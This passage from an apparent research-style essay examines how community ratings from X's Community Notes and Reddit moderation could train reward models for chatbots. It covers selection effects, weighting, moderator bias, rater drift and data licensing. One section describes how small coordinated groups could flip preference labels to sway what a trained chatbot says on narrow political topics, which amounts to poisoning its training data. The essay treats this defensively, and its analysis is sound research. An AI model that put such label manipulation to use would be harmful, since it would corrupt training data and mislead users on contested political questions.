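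Replacing the participants themselves with prompted models would be riskier. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more than the human groups they were imitating. If simulated raters also agreed too much about political answers, a reward model trained on their ratings would overestimate how much real people agree about those answers.

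Researchers have also tried different ways of combining the kind of ratings in the top row of the table, but not bridging. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on recruited raters' scores in three forms: every individual rating, the majority's choice and the average.

Calculating bridging scores from paid crowd ratings is practical. In the Supernotes experiment, each participant also rated ten existing notes known to divide the opposing camps. De and colleagues used those ratings to estimate the participant's place on X's viewpoint axis, which let them calculate bridging scores from the paid ratings. Participants earned $15 an hour and took a median of 25.5 minutes per survey, so each rating of a test note cost about 27 cents before fees. At that price, 10,000 notes with 36 ratings each would cost about $96,000.

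The axis still came from Community Notes, whose archive of ratings is far larger than most developers could afford to buy. Its contributors also volunteer to check posts, and may know more than paid raters about the subjects they choose. But no published work has shown that a jury trained on their ratings selects better texts than one trained on paid ratings. The gains from predicting individual reactions, at least, first appeared with crowd raters.

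A developer could fill in the whole table with one experiment. Community members and crowd raters, in equal numbers and with the same mix of viewpoints, would rate the same political answers. The developer would train two reward models on each group's ratings, one to predict the average and one to predict the bridging score, then use each of the four to train a separate copy of the same language model. People from both camps who had not done any of the rating would judge the four models' answers, and fact-checkers would look for errors. If the two models trained on bridging scores won by similar margins, the improvement would be due to the bridging formula, and the developer would not need ratings from community members.

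### From a short note to a long conversation

A Community Note corrects one claim in 280 characters. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control may continue for ten turns, and many of the questions won't have a factual answer. For example, linking to a source can't settle how much weight a city should give to current tenants over people who want to move there.

Li and Bakker's results give some reason to expect the benefits to weaken when people disagree about values. Their system had its largest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which it lacked the tools to check. There is even less to look up when the disagreement is about values.

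Training on notes also doesn't teach a model to stay fair over several turns. A chatbot could explain in one reply that rent control can reduce the supply of housing, in the next that it can discourage repairs, and in a third that it often helps well-off tenants. Both camps might accept each reply as accurate and polite. Together, though, the replies make a case against rent control and leave out how it helps tenants who would otherwise have to move. Raters who scored each reply separately could miss this, so they would have to see the whole conversation.

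The Habermas Machine is better evidence on values, because its participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. People who disagreed could often endorse the same statement. But the system was built to find what everyone's written opinions had in common, and a user deciding how to vote on rent control also needs to know where the two sides disagree, and why. Tessler and colleagues warn that in much larger groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. Their original design deliberately left out any judgment of whether the opinions were well informed.

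Developers training a chatbot should therefore ask raters whether an answer describes their side's reasons as they would, not whether they agree with it. People on both sides can say yes and still disagree about rent control. A vague answer that gives nobody's reasons should score badly.

Some of what a model learns from notes should carry over more easily. Neutral wording and good sources are useful in any factual part of a conversation. It also helps to know when a correction is unwelcome. For example, a user who says that politicians never read the bills they vote on may be complaining rather than making a claim to check. Note ratings also have an advantage over ratings from chatbot users, because the people rating a note are mostly onlookers, while a user who rates a reply to their own question may reward it for agreeing with them.

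Length is more likely to cause trouble, since reward models already tend to overvalue it. R Street found that the median AI note had 363 characters including links, compared with 245 for human notes. If raters like the extra context, training on their ratings could make a reward model overvalue length even more. X's character limit restricts how long a note can get, but a conversation would have no such limit.

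As a cheap first test, a developer could train a model on notes alone and ask people from both camps to compare its conversations with the untrained model's. If only the short factual replies improved, the developer would need ratings of conversations. At five minutes per rating and $15 an hour, 36 ratings per conversation would cost $45, so labelling 2,000 conversations would cost about $90,000.

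## Who takes part and whom they represent

Developers who use a community's existing ratings can't choose the raters, as they could if they paid 36 people to rate a conversation. Members have already decided whether to join, how long to stay and what to judge. Each of these decisions can cause a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or comments observed are not a random sample. A reward model trained on the ratings learns the distorted preferences as if everybody shared them.

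### Who joins

Most Americans use neither Reddit nor X. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), a survey of 5,022 adults, found that 26% use Reddit and 21% use X. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less.

Even fewer people follow the news on these sites. According to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), 9% of adults regularly get news on Reddit and 10% on X. The table breaks these figures down by group, using a survey Pew ran in August 2025.

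| Group | Regularly get news on Reddit | Regularly get news on X |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 13% | 17% |
| Women | 6% | 8% |
| Aged 18–29 | 18% | 21% |
| Aged 65 and over | 1% | 5% |
| Democrats and leaners | 12% | 10% |
| Republicans and leaners | 7% | 14% |

If the two parties were equally large, about 63% of partisans who get news on Reddit would be Democrats, and 58% of those who get news on X would be Republicans. A reward model trained on votes from across Reddit would therefore give too much weight to the tastes of young, male and Democratic users. A single subreddit can lean much further in the same direction, or lean in the opposite one.

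The partisan lean of a platform's users can also reverse. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X. By 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did. A developer who pools ratings from both years gets a mixture that doesn't represent X's users in either year.

People who rate notes are a small subset of X's users. To sign up, they need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). About 1.3 million people had rated at least one note by December 2025. The public data identifies them only by pseudonymous codes, so researchers have to infer their politics from their ratings.

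Nudo and colleagues measured raters' partisanship using notes on posts by authors whose party they could infer. They gave each rater with at least 30 ratings a score from −1 (always siding with Democrats) to +1 (always siding with Republicans). The average was −0.08, a slight Democratic lean, but this lean may not be real because the score counts approving a note on a Republican's post as siding with Democrats. A rater who approved 100 corrections, 60 on Republicans' posts and 40 on Democrats', would score −0.2 even if they favoured neither party. Nudo and colleagues cite evidence that contributors flag Republicans' posts more often.

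The evidence on moderators concerns their values more than their party. Even if moderators matched members in age and politics, a reward model trained on moderation records would learn the moderators' own priorities. In Weld's surveys, for example, moderators valued democracy less than members did.

### Who stays and who comments

A political forum can stay civil because civil people join it or because people behave differently once they are there. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, compared four processes that could keep a subreddit's norms stable:

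- **Self-selection:** people whose habits already fit are the ones who join.
- **Pre-entry learning:** newcomers pick up the norms before their first comment, for example by reading.
- **Post-entry learning:** newcomers adjust after they start commenting, for example in response to votes and removals.
- **Retention:** people who fit in stay, and the others leave.

The researchers studied political subreddits with distinctive and stable levels of toxic comments, and compared newcomers' first comments with what they had written elsewhere. The largest source of stability was what newcomers learned before joining. Their comments nearly matched the toxicity of the new subreddit from the start, but they kept posting toxic comments at their old rates in other political subreddits.

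*Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) also found that regulars of left-wing and socialist subreddits, where toxicity was low, became more toxic when they posted elsewhere.

This is mostly good news for a developer. Many ordinary partisans seem able to write civilly when a forum expects it, so the comments on civil forums probably don't come only from unusually civil people.

But these results are about toxicity, not opinions. A conservative who reads r/socialism before posting might adopt a milder tone or not post at all. If most conservatives stay away, a reward model gets almost no good examples of their arguments. It may then score those arguments poorly just because they are rare in its training data.

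Writers whose first note was published were far more likely to contribute again, according to Laprevotte's account of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). X publishes notes on immigration much less often than notes on scams, so people who start with immigration will usually get less encouragement. If they give up more often, the archive will gradually lose the writers whose work would be most useful for political training.

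Weld found that long-standing Reddit users rated their communities lower on quality and trustworthiness than newer users did. They may be harder to please, or they may remember when the community was better. Either way, a reward model trained mostly on their judgments would learn a stricter standard than newcomers apply.

### A few people supply most of the ratings

Even among people who stay, activity varies widely. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters produced 80% of all note ratings. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 28.9% of contributors had rated fewer than ten notes. X's scoring code excludes these contributors, along with notes that have fewer than five ratings. Together, these filters removed more than a quarter of the contributors but only 1.5% of the ratings.

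Ordinary training adds up the prediction error over all ratings, so someone who has rated 4,000 notes counts 100 times as much as someone who has rated 40. Nudo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of raters were more sharply divided into two camps than the rest and leaned Republican. The typical rating may therefore come from someone who is more partisan than the typical rater and on a different political side.

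To test how much the most active raters affect notes' labels, Nudo and colleagues reran X's scoring code without them. When they removed ten raters, 4,587 of 152,565 notes (3%) lost their "helpful" label. When they removed the top 10,000, who are less than 1% of all raters, only 69% of the notes labelled "not helpful" in either the original run or the new one had that label in both.

These figures overstate the influence of the raters' politics because removing very active raters also removes many ratings, which by itself lowers notes' scores. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the change comes from having fewer ratings.

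A developer can limit this bias by capping the number of ratings used from each person. However, a cap discards ratings from the most active people, whose viewpoint factors the algorithm can estimate best.

A preference pair is cleanest when the same person has judged both notes on a post. Few raters do that, but selecting those who do seems harmless. Li and Bakker compared people who had rated every note on a post with all the raters in their study, and found little difference in leniency or political leaning.

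### Which posts people choose to judge

In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied partisan choices in the pilot version of Community Notes. They combined the public notes and ratings with the tweets themselves to learn how people behave when they can choose what to rate (Tech Policy Press, *Researchers explore partisanship in Twitter crowdsourced fact checking program Birdwatch*). Contributors tended to call opponents' posts misleading and to rate notes by their own side as helpful, according to Mohammadi and colleagues in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

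Later data from the full system fits this pattern. Judging by viewpoint factors, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress appealed more to left-leaning raters, while 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members appealed more to right-leaning raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that contributors leaned towards their own side in 71.2% of the notes they wrote.

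Raters also return to the same authors. Nudo and colleagues counted how many different authors' posts each rater had dealt with. For very active raters, the number levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random.

The bias this causes is hard to correct. Suppose 80 right-leaning people and 20 left-leaning people rate a note on a Democratic senator's post. The bridging formula can adjust for the imbalance in numbers. But if most people on the left scrolled past, the 20 who rated the note may be the senator's keenest defenders, and the formula would still treat their ratings as typical of the left. In simulations, Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm was highly sensitive to raters' bias against notes that don't fit their views.

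Partisan raters can still be right. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and for 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed. This is a lenient test, but it suggests that contributors weren't just flagging whatever they disliked. It doesn't cover the false posts they ignored. If each side corrects only the other, every correction can be accurate and the data will still contain little of the best evidence of fairness, which is people accepting corrections of their own side.

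X tries to influence which notes contributors rate. Its Community Notes documentation describes a "Needs Your Help" tab and alerts that direct contributors to promising notes on posts likely to be widely seen. These features are also meant to gather ratings from people with different points of view. They should broaden the mix of raters, but they concentrate ratings on prominent posts, and contributors can ignore the suggestions.

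### Ratings from people the system picks

A more direct remedy is to stop raters from choosing which notes they rate, as X does when it shows contributors notes at random. X marks the resulting ratings "population_sampled" in its public data. Ordinary raters have usually come across the post in their own feed, so they tend to be interested in the subject already.

Laprevotte used these ratings to test the precedent rule. A developer could test a reward model the same way, by training it on ordinary ratings and checking how well it predicts the ratings of randomly chosen people in each camp. If it predicts ordinary ratings well but the randomly chosen people's ratings badly, it has learned the habits of people who seek out notes to judge.

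The remedy is partial because the "population" consists of contributors, not the public. It reduces the bias that comes from people choosing what to judge, but it can't include people who never joined or have left. Contributors can also skip a note they are shown, and the ones who rate it may be those who care about the subject. Some notes also have few ratings. Laprevotte included notes with as few as three, which is enough to compare large groups of notes but not to score each one reliably.

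### What is left to collect

A note is hard to learn from without the post it corrects, and by March 2025 the posts behind 16.5% of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied were no longer available. The loss may also be partisan. Among surviving American posts with a proposed note, 8.3% of those by left-leaning authors and 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors had a published note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that this gap may arise because left-leaning authors delete their corrected posts more often. If so, a model trained on the surviving posts would overestimate the right's share of errors.

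X keeps only its newest public release available, so earlier ratings can be lost. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted their model to 212.9 million ratings from the release of June 14, 2026, but the release of July 5 contained only 55.7 million usable ones. A developer who hadn't saved the earlier file would have had about a quarter as much data, and it might not have been a representative sample.

A developer's choice of subreddits can leave out people who discuss politics on Reddit. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, found plenty of political talk in communities devoted to other subjects. A model trained only on political subreddits would learn from people who go looking for political argument and miss the milder conversations where politics comes up by chance.

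Small language communities barely appear in the data. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos scored were in Greek script, and the typical one had 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes. Because shrinkage lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, a reward model trained on those scores would underrate good Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the share of Greek notes published rose from 7.76% to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate of 10.85%.

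### What weighting can correct

Survey researchers deal with unrepresentative samples by giving some people's answers more weight. The weight for a group $g$ is

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the target population}}{\text{share of } g \text{ among the raters}}.$$

Suppose 1,000 people rate an answer about rent control. Camp A has 900 of them, and 80% approve. Camp B has 100, and 30% approve. In total, 750 people approve, so raw approval is 75%. If the two camps should count equally, each member of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each member of B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Weighted approval is then 55%, the midpoint of 80% and 30%.

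The correction costs precision, because half of the result now depends on 100 people. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

The next table adds a target population that is 60% A and 40% B. The last column applies the rule for how training amplifies majorities, treating approval as the share of people who prefer this answer to one alternative. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer.

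| Target | Approval | Effective sample | How often the trained model gives this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters as they are | 75% | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 60% A, 40% B | 60% | 500 | 98% |
| Equal camps | 55% | 360 | 88% |

Choosing the target means deciding whom the model should serve, and the ratings don't determine that choice. With an effective sample of 360, the margin of error on the 55% is about five points either way. Across that range, the trained model could use the answer anywhere from half the time to 98% of the time. Gottfried and Park handle a similar problem in their survey by trimming the most extreme weights, which gives up some of the correction to gain precision.

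Weighting can't correct for people who have left. The 100 members of B may be what is left of a larger group. Suppose 300 others quit, and only 10% of them would have approved. Approval among all 400 would be 15%, and the equal-camp result would be 47.5%, so a majority would become a minority. Giving the remaining members more weight makes the error worse, because those who stayed aren't typical of the group.

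A developer can partly check whether raters who left had different standards from those who stayed by comparing the two groups' ratings of the same notes. This requires that the archive still hold the ratings of those who left, which it may.

The formula divides by zero for a group with no raters. A developer can't use weights to learn what tenants who have never heard of the forum would think of its arguments about rent control. Bridging has the same limits, and it also assumes that the people who took part represent those who didn't. Without penalties, the bridging score here would also be 55%.

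### When skill matters more than representation

Some selection of participants is deliberate and may improve the labels. A norm for good discussion doesn't have to match the average person's preference. Most readers of a political thread might enjoy a clever insult to the other side, but a forum can have good reasons to discourage it. On r/AskHistorians, visitors upvote attractive answers that moderators remove for lack of evidence, so a few dozen committed moderators would be a better guide to historical accuracy than a representative sample of those visitors.

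Martel told MIT Sloan that political partisanship is also a good incentive to check facts. Someone who wants to prove a senator wrong may read the whole bill, while a crowd rater paid per task has little reason to open the link.

Community Notes selects for skill directly. According to its *Contributor scores*, it gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying notes that people with different points of view will find helpful. A rating usually counts towards a contributor's score only if they made it before the note's first verdict, so people can't improve their score by copying the verdict. As with The Motte's volunteers, though, people who share the community's blind spots will score well.

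Whether to use skilled or representative raters depends on what the label is supposed to measure. If raters are deciding whether a source supports a claim about evictions, the developer should use the most skilled raters available, and can test them on cases where experts have established the answer. Their politics matters only if it affects their accuracy. If they are deciding how blunt or detailed an answer should be, no group has special expertise, and a representative paid panel is the better choice.

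Judging whether an answer is fair takes both experienced moderators and people who hold the view it describes. A moderator may be excellent at spotting a sneer, but supporters of rent control have to say whether an answer gives their reasons as they would. The developer needs ordinary supporters as well as the activists who turn up to rate, so the sample should be representative within each camp, even if each camp gets equal weight.

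A community's norm can also be worth teaching when its members are very different from the public. The Motte's moderators can apply the forum's rules consistently without representing anyone. But if a developer wants to apply those rules to a chatbot that the public uses, its users should have a say in whether the rules are right.

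## Capture, drift and coordinated rating

A community can have the right mix of members and still produce misleading labels. Its moderators may favour one side, its standards may change over the years, or a group of raters may work together to promote or bury something. Training a chatbot on those labels spreads the harm further.

### Moderators who remove opposing views

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically-biased Moderation drives Echo Chamber Formation*, studied removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that went against their own politics. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias was not limited to one side. Dataconomy (2024) gives the average political position as 58 for users and 62 for moderators, on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican)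 to 100 (staunch Democrat). Moderators as a whole are therefore politically close to users. The problem is more likely to come from individual subreddits, where moderators of either party judge visitors from the other.

Huang and colleagues found that removing a user's comment also discouraged that user from posting political comments in the same subreddit later. A developer who recovered every removed comment would still lack the ones people decided not to write.

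Experiments can show whether people treat opponents differently when the comments are equally polite. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues asked people to help moderate what they thought was a real blog. In the first of three studies, 223 participants judged 40 comments, of which 15 supported abortion rights and 15 opposed them. Across the studies, people removed comments they disagreed with more often than those they agreed with, even when the opposing comments were courteous. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* puts the gap at about 13% to 18%, apparently in percentage points, for people whose identity was closely tied to the cause, and 0% to 9% for the others. Volunteer moderators of political forums may well resemble the first group.

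The best evidence from a real forum shows a smaller bias. Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, analysed 350,376 posts from Big Issues Debate, a political group on the knitting site Ravelry. They controlled for the amount of rule-breaking behaviour in each post, because people with unpopular views might behave worse. Moderators still acted more often against members with unpopular views, who on this forum tended to be conservatives, but the effect was small and the members affected often exaggerated it. Ravelry's rules may have limited the bias by barring moderators from taking part in the debates they moderated.

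Training can amplify a small bias in moderation. Suppose moderators remove 10% of the majority's comments and 12% of equally well-behaved comments by the minority. A developer pairs kept comments with removed ones from the other side. The majority's comment wins about 55% of these pairs. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither side, the trained model would favour the majority's side about 89% of the time. Pairing comments from the same side avoids this particular problem.

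Most Ravelry members whose posts were moderated accepted that they had broken a rule, but complained that other people got away with the same thing. If they were right, the worst errors are in the comments that stayed up, which a developer would use as the preferred examples in training. It would help to ask a politically mixed panel whether a sample of those comments from each political side also breaks the rules.

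Big Issues Debate is unusually well suited to such checks. Its moderators cross out offending text instead of deleting it, and they give a reason. Members can mark a post "agree" or "disagree" separately from "educational" or "interesting", so a developer can see whether moderators were harsher on posts that members disagreed with.

The evidence on whether moderators silence their critics is harder to interpret. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert found that moderators across Reddit remove criticism and abuse of moderators. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) reports that the average community removes 102 posts and comments that don't mention the moderators for every one that does. Such removals are therefore a small share of the total, but moderators may still remove posts and comments about themselves at a higher rate than others. If one in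 1,000 mentioned the moderators, for example, they would be removing those about ten times as often as the rest.

Moderators also usually choose their successors. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) cites a study of 683 wikis in which, on average, a small group came to control the positions of authority as the wiki grew. Other researchers think experienced leaders help communities survive. Either way, a team that recruits people like itself will label consistently even if its standard is unfair, so agreement among moderators is poor evidence of fairness.

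### Rewarding raters for agreement

The Motte's volunteer review and Community Notes give more influence to people whose judgments match earlier decisions, which also preserves the standard behind those decisions. If a forum's moderators are harder on supporters of gun control, reviewers with the same bias gain influence, and the bias can continue after those moderators leave.

Raters may also adapt their behaviour to how they are scored. In September 2022, Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a rater's judgment matches a note's eventual verdict and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters in the smaller viewpoint camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Controversial notes' share of that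 camp's ratings also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

This is consistent with minority raters feeling pressure to conform, but a comparison over time can't prove it. Elon Musk bought Twitter that same October, and Community Notes relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hidden disagreement, but the correlation would also fall if people had become less partisan.

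If raters do conform, they can make a divisive note look like a bridging one. Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rating as a compromise,

$$a = \rho\, r + (1-\rho)\, m,$$

where $r$ is what the rater really thinks, $m$ is the verdict they expect, and $\rho$ is the weight they put on their own opinion. Take note A from the earlier example, which all 80 raters in one camp like and all 20 in the other reject. If those 20 expect it to pass and set $\rho$ at 0.5, they each give it 0.5 ("somewhat helpful") instead of 0. Without penalties, the bridging score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the viewpoint factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The note now passes easily, and a developer looking at the ratings would have no way to tell that one camp privately rejects it.

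Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint and leniency. The weight is $1/\sigma_u^2$, where $\sigma_u^2$ is the average squared error in predicting rater $u$. Someone whose typical error is 0.1 gets nine times the weight of someone whose typical error is 0.3, even if they regularly disagree with the majority. On Community Notes data, this weighting cut the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. But a person who always rates along party lines is predictable too, so the method rewards consistency whether or not it comes from careful judgment.

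*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) defends unequal weights by arguing that rating notes is a way to pool information rather than an election. Its method gives less influence to people whose ratings provide no information about a note's quality beyond what their politics already explains. An expert who spots a flaw that most people miss can gain influence, but only once later raters agree with the expert. That may never happen, because many notes get few ratings after the first days.

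Whichever weights a developer chooses, it makes sense to train a second reward model on the unweighted ratings. If raters from the smaller camp clearly prefer the answers this second model chooses, the weights are probably removing legitimate disagreement.

### When the same label changes meaning

Labels can also drift without anyone trying to influence them. On Community Notes, publishing a note changes how people rate it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that after a note appears, raters who share its viewpoint become more supportive, while those with the opposite viewpoint become less supportive. This split is much stronger for notes that later disappear.

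The contributors also change. According to Truong and colleagues, 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. The scoring has changed too. Laprevotte dates the launch of the Gaussian scorer to November 10, 2025, so "helpful" doesn't mean quite the same thing before and after that date.

A subreddit can keep its name and rules while a different group of people comes to decide what gets upvoted. *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (2025) found that users of far-right communities that Reddit later banned moved towards conservative subreddits during the 2016 election, and continued to influence discussion there after the bans.

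Long-standing members often say that a forum has declined, but it is hard to establish what declined and when. An anonymous reader tried to do so in a review for Astral Codex Ten (2025), the successor to Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. The review is an amateur's commentary, though it draws on about 1.8 million comments. The reader had not personally noticed a decline and was surprised to find breaks in the data around 2016–17 and in 2021, when the blog moved to Substack. But the best period depends on the measure:

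| Measure | Best period |
|---|---|
| Comments per post | April 2016 |
| Fewest comments without a reply | 2016 |
| Longest comments | 2017 |
| Lowest toxicity score | 2021 |
| Deepest chains of replies | 2025 |

A developer who wanted to train only on the blog's golden age would have to decide which of these mattered. The causes are uncertain too. Substack brought a new interface and new readers. In 2016 Alexander also began posting open discussion threads twice a week instead of once every two weeks, which may have spread the same commenters across more threads.

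Members of The Motte, which grew out of the same blog's community, have also argued about their forum's decline. Replying to another member's "postmortem", one member blamed newcomers who had not absorbed the forum's culture of testing ideas. The member said they treated any challenge as simply wrong and made increasingly outlandish claims without evidence. This is one person's opinion, offered without data. If it's right, though, a nomination from the forum's early years and a recent one may reward different things, even though members choose the same menu option for both.

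### Dating and re-testing the data

A developer should record when each comment was written, when the community judged it, and which rules or scoring code applied at the time. With Community Notes, the developer can run a single version of the code on ratings from every year, so that "helpful" has one definition throughout. Alimohammadi and colleagues did this with a version from 2022 and checked the results against one from 2025. Using a single version can't correct for changes in the raters.

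Testing a model on newer comments than it trained on will reveal some drift, as it did for PrefPalette. But a fall in accuracy could mean that people now write about different subjects, or that they judge the same writing differently. To distinguish these causes, the developer could ask current members to judge a few hundred old comments mixed with recent ones, with the dates, authors and verdicts hidden.

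Suppose current members agree with one another on 80% of the old comments. If they also agree with about 80% of the original verdicts, the standard probably hasn't changed. If they agree with only 60%, it has changed, and the developer has to choose between the old standard and the new one. If the forum has become more partisan, the new standard will produce worse labels for training. The developer should therefore also ask people from both political camps which set of verdicts seems fairer, and repeat the exercise before each new round of training.

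### Small groups that rate together

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, tested how well bridging protects against coordinated voting. They found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the publication threshold, but could not do so for any note that scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

These figures apply only to the core algorithm. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that rate together. Because of this research, it now also compares each note's score with a score based only on ratings it solicited from contributors, and withholds the note if the difference is too large. Publication also attracts more raters, who may vote a bad note back down.

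A developer who calculates bridging scores with the core formula alone gets none of that protection. X's open-source code includes the new safeguard, so running the full code would be safer. For a smaller forum without such safeguards, the developer could pay a random sample of members to judge some of the same comments, then look for large differences from the existing ratings.

Groups of raters can also suppress helpful notes. Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with some raters deliberately marking down helpful notes from one side. When about 20% of raters did this, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% of raters doing this could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

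In one version of the simulation, bad raters marked down helpful notes from both sides. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its verdicts, but this filter stopped working once bad raters made up about 12% of all raters. By then they had shifted the verdicts, so their ratings no longer looked unusual.

In the real dataset that Truong and colleagues used to calibrate their simulation, five per cent would be about 58,000 accounts. Their results are therefore about a large campaign, while Selvam and colleagues show how few ratings might change a single note. A developer could find a suppression campaign harder to notice than a bad note that gets published. The campaign leaves a dataset in which one side seems to write very few good notes. A sudden fall in one side's publication rate is a warning sign, though a change in the news or the scoring code could cause the same fall.

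Defending against one kind of manipulation can make another easier. In Laprevotte's tests, adding the precedent rule to X's system reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it increased the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%.

Laprevotte also writes that Meta found its own notes system too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries, but the concerns in the cited source are those of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board says that notes could improve discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. In the full opinion, it also raises concerns about coordinated disinformation networks. Meta was more cautious, describing the programme as at an "early stage of product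 development" with limited data, according to the Board's *Board to Review Meta’s Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025). In its response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta says it already tracks many of the factors the Board recommended. These documents show concern about manipulation but don't measure how often it happens.

### Why training raises the stakes

A bad note on X misleads the readers of one post, and other raters can still get it taken down. A model trained on that note may repeat the error every time it answers a similar question, and will keep doing so after the community has corrected the mistake, until the developer retrains it.

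One label matters most when there are few others on the subject. Suppose a dataset has 40 preference pairs about rent control, and each side's answer wins 20. If a group flips one label, the count becomes 21 to 19. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal model would give the favoured answer about 73% of the time instead of 50%. Real training usually amplifies majorities less than this, and a reward model also learns from pairs on other subjects. Still, a few people can have the most influence on the narrowest political topics, so a developer should check those by hand.

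Training also gives people a new reason to cheat. Someone who wouldn't bother to manipulate a forum's awards might do it to change what a popular chatbot tells people about immigration. Selvam and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how strategic voting can raise a model's position on public leaderboards.

The model's answers can then return to the community as posts. AI systems already submit notes on X, and forum members can paste in a chatbot's argument without saying so. In the rent control example, suppose human posts remain evenly divided, but 30% of next year's posts come from the model, which gives the favoured answer 73% of the time. That answer will then appear in about 57% of posts. If the next model starts from this mixture and trains on the same 40 pairs, it will give the favoured answer about 78% of the time, even though nobody has tampered with any more labels.

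In this simple case, the loop levels off at just under 80%, because people keep writing as they did before. It could go higher if they began to imitate the chatbot or stopped arguing against it. Developers can limit the effect by marking posts known to come from AI and keeping a test set from before chatbots were common. They can't identify every post a member wrote with a chatbot's help, so the older test set will become more useful over time, even as its topics go out of date.

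### Whether crowd raters are safer

Crowd raters have political biases too. In the first study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk removed opposing comments even though they had no forum to defend. Companies can also impose their own standards on raters. OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, which resembles how The Motte weights its volunteers.

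Paid raters change over time as well. Ashokkumar and colleagues invited their participants back after two weeks, and 38% didn't return. They also mention reports that the quality of Mechanical Turk's workers fell in 2018, a year after their study. A company can at least give new raters the old instructions and test them on old examples, whereas a developer can't require a forum's members to follow instructions or take tests.

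The clearest advantage of crowd raters is protection against coordination. The company decides who sees which answers, so a group can't easily target one question about abortion. But one person may still run several accounts. Ashokkumar and colleagues removed 32 of their 477 initial respondents for duplicate internet addresses or worker identities, although some may have been different people sharing a connection.

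Outsiders can sometimes check a community's work. Anyone can download X's ratings and look for suspicious patterns, and Selvam and colleagues used them to study the weakness and help fix it. The same openness helps people who want to exploit the system. A company's private ratings are harder to attack from outside, but if its instructions favour one side, the public has to rely on the company to find out.

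## Permission to use community judgments

X publishes its Community Notes ratings so that outsiders can check them, but its terms don't let other companies train a large language model on them. Reddit licenses its members' comments to AI companies and has sued others it accuses of taking them without permission. The people who wrote and judged this material usually have no say in either case.

### X's public data and its training ban

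On its help page, X invites anyone to audit or analyse the Community Notes code and data, or to suggest improvements. However, its developer agreement, as updated in October 2025, forbids using X's content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model" (X, 2025). Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, dates the ban to June 4, 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, had bought X that March. Vidonne suggests that X wanted to reserve the posts for its own models, and perhaps to sell access to chosen partners.

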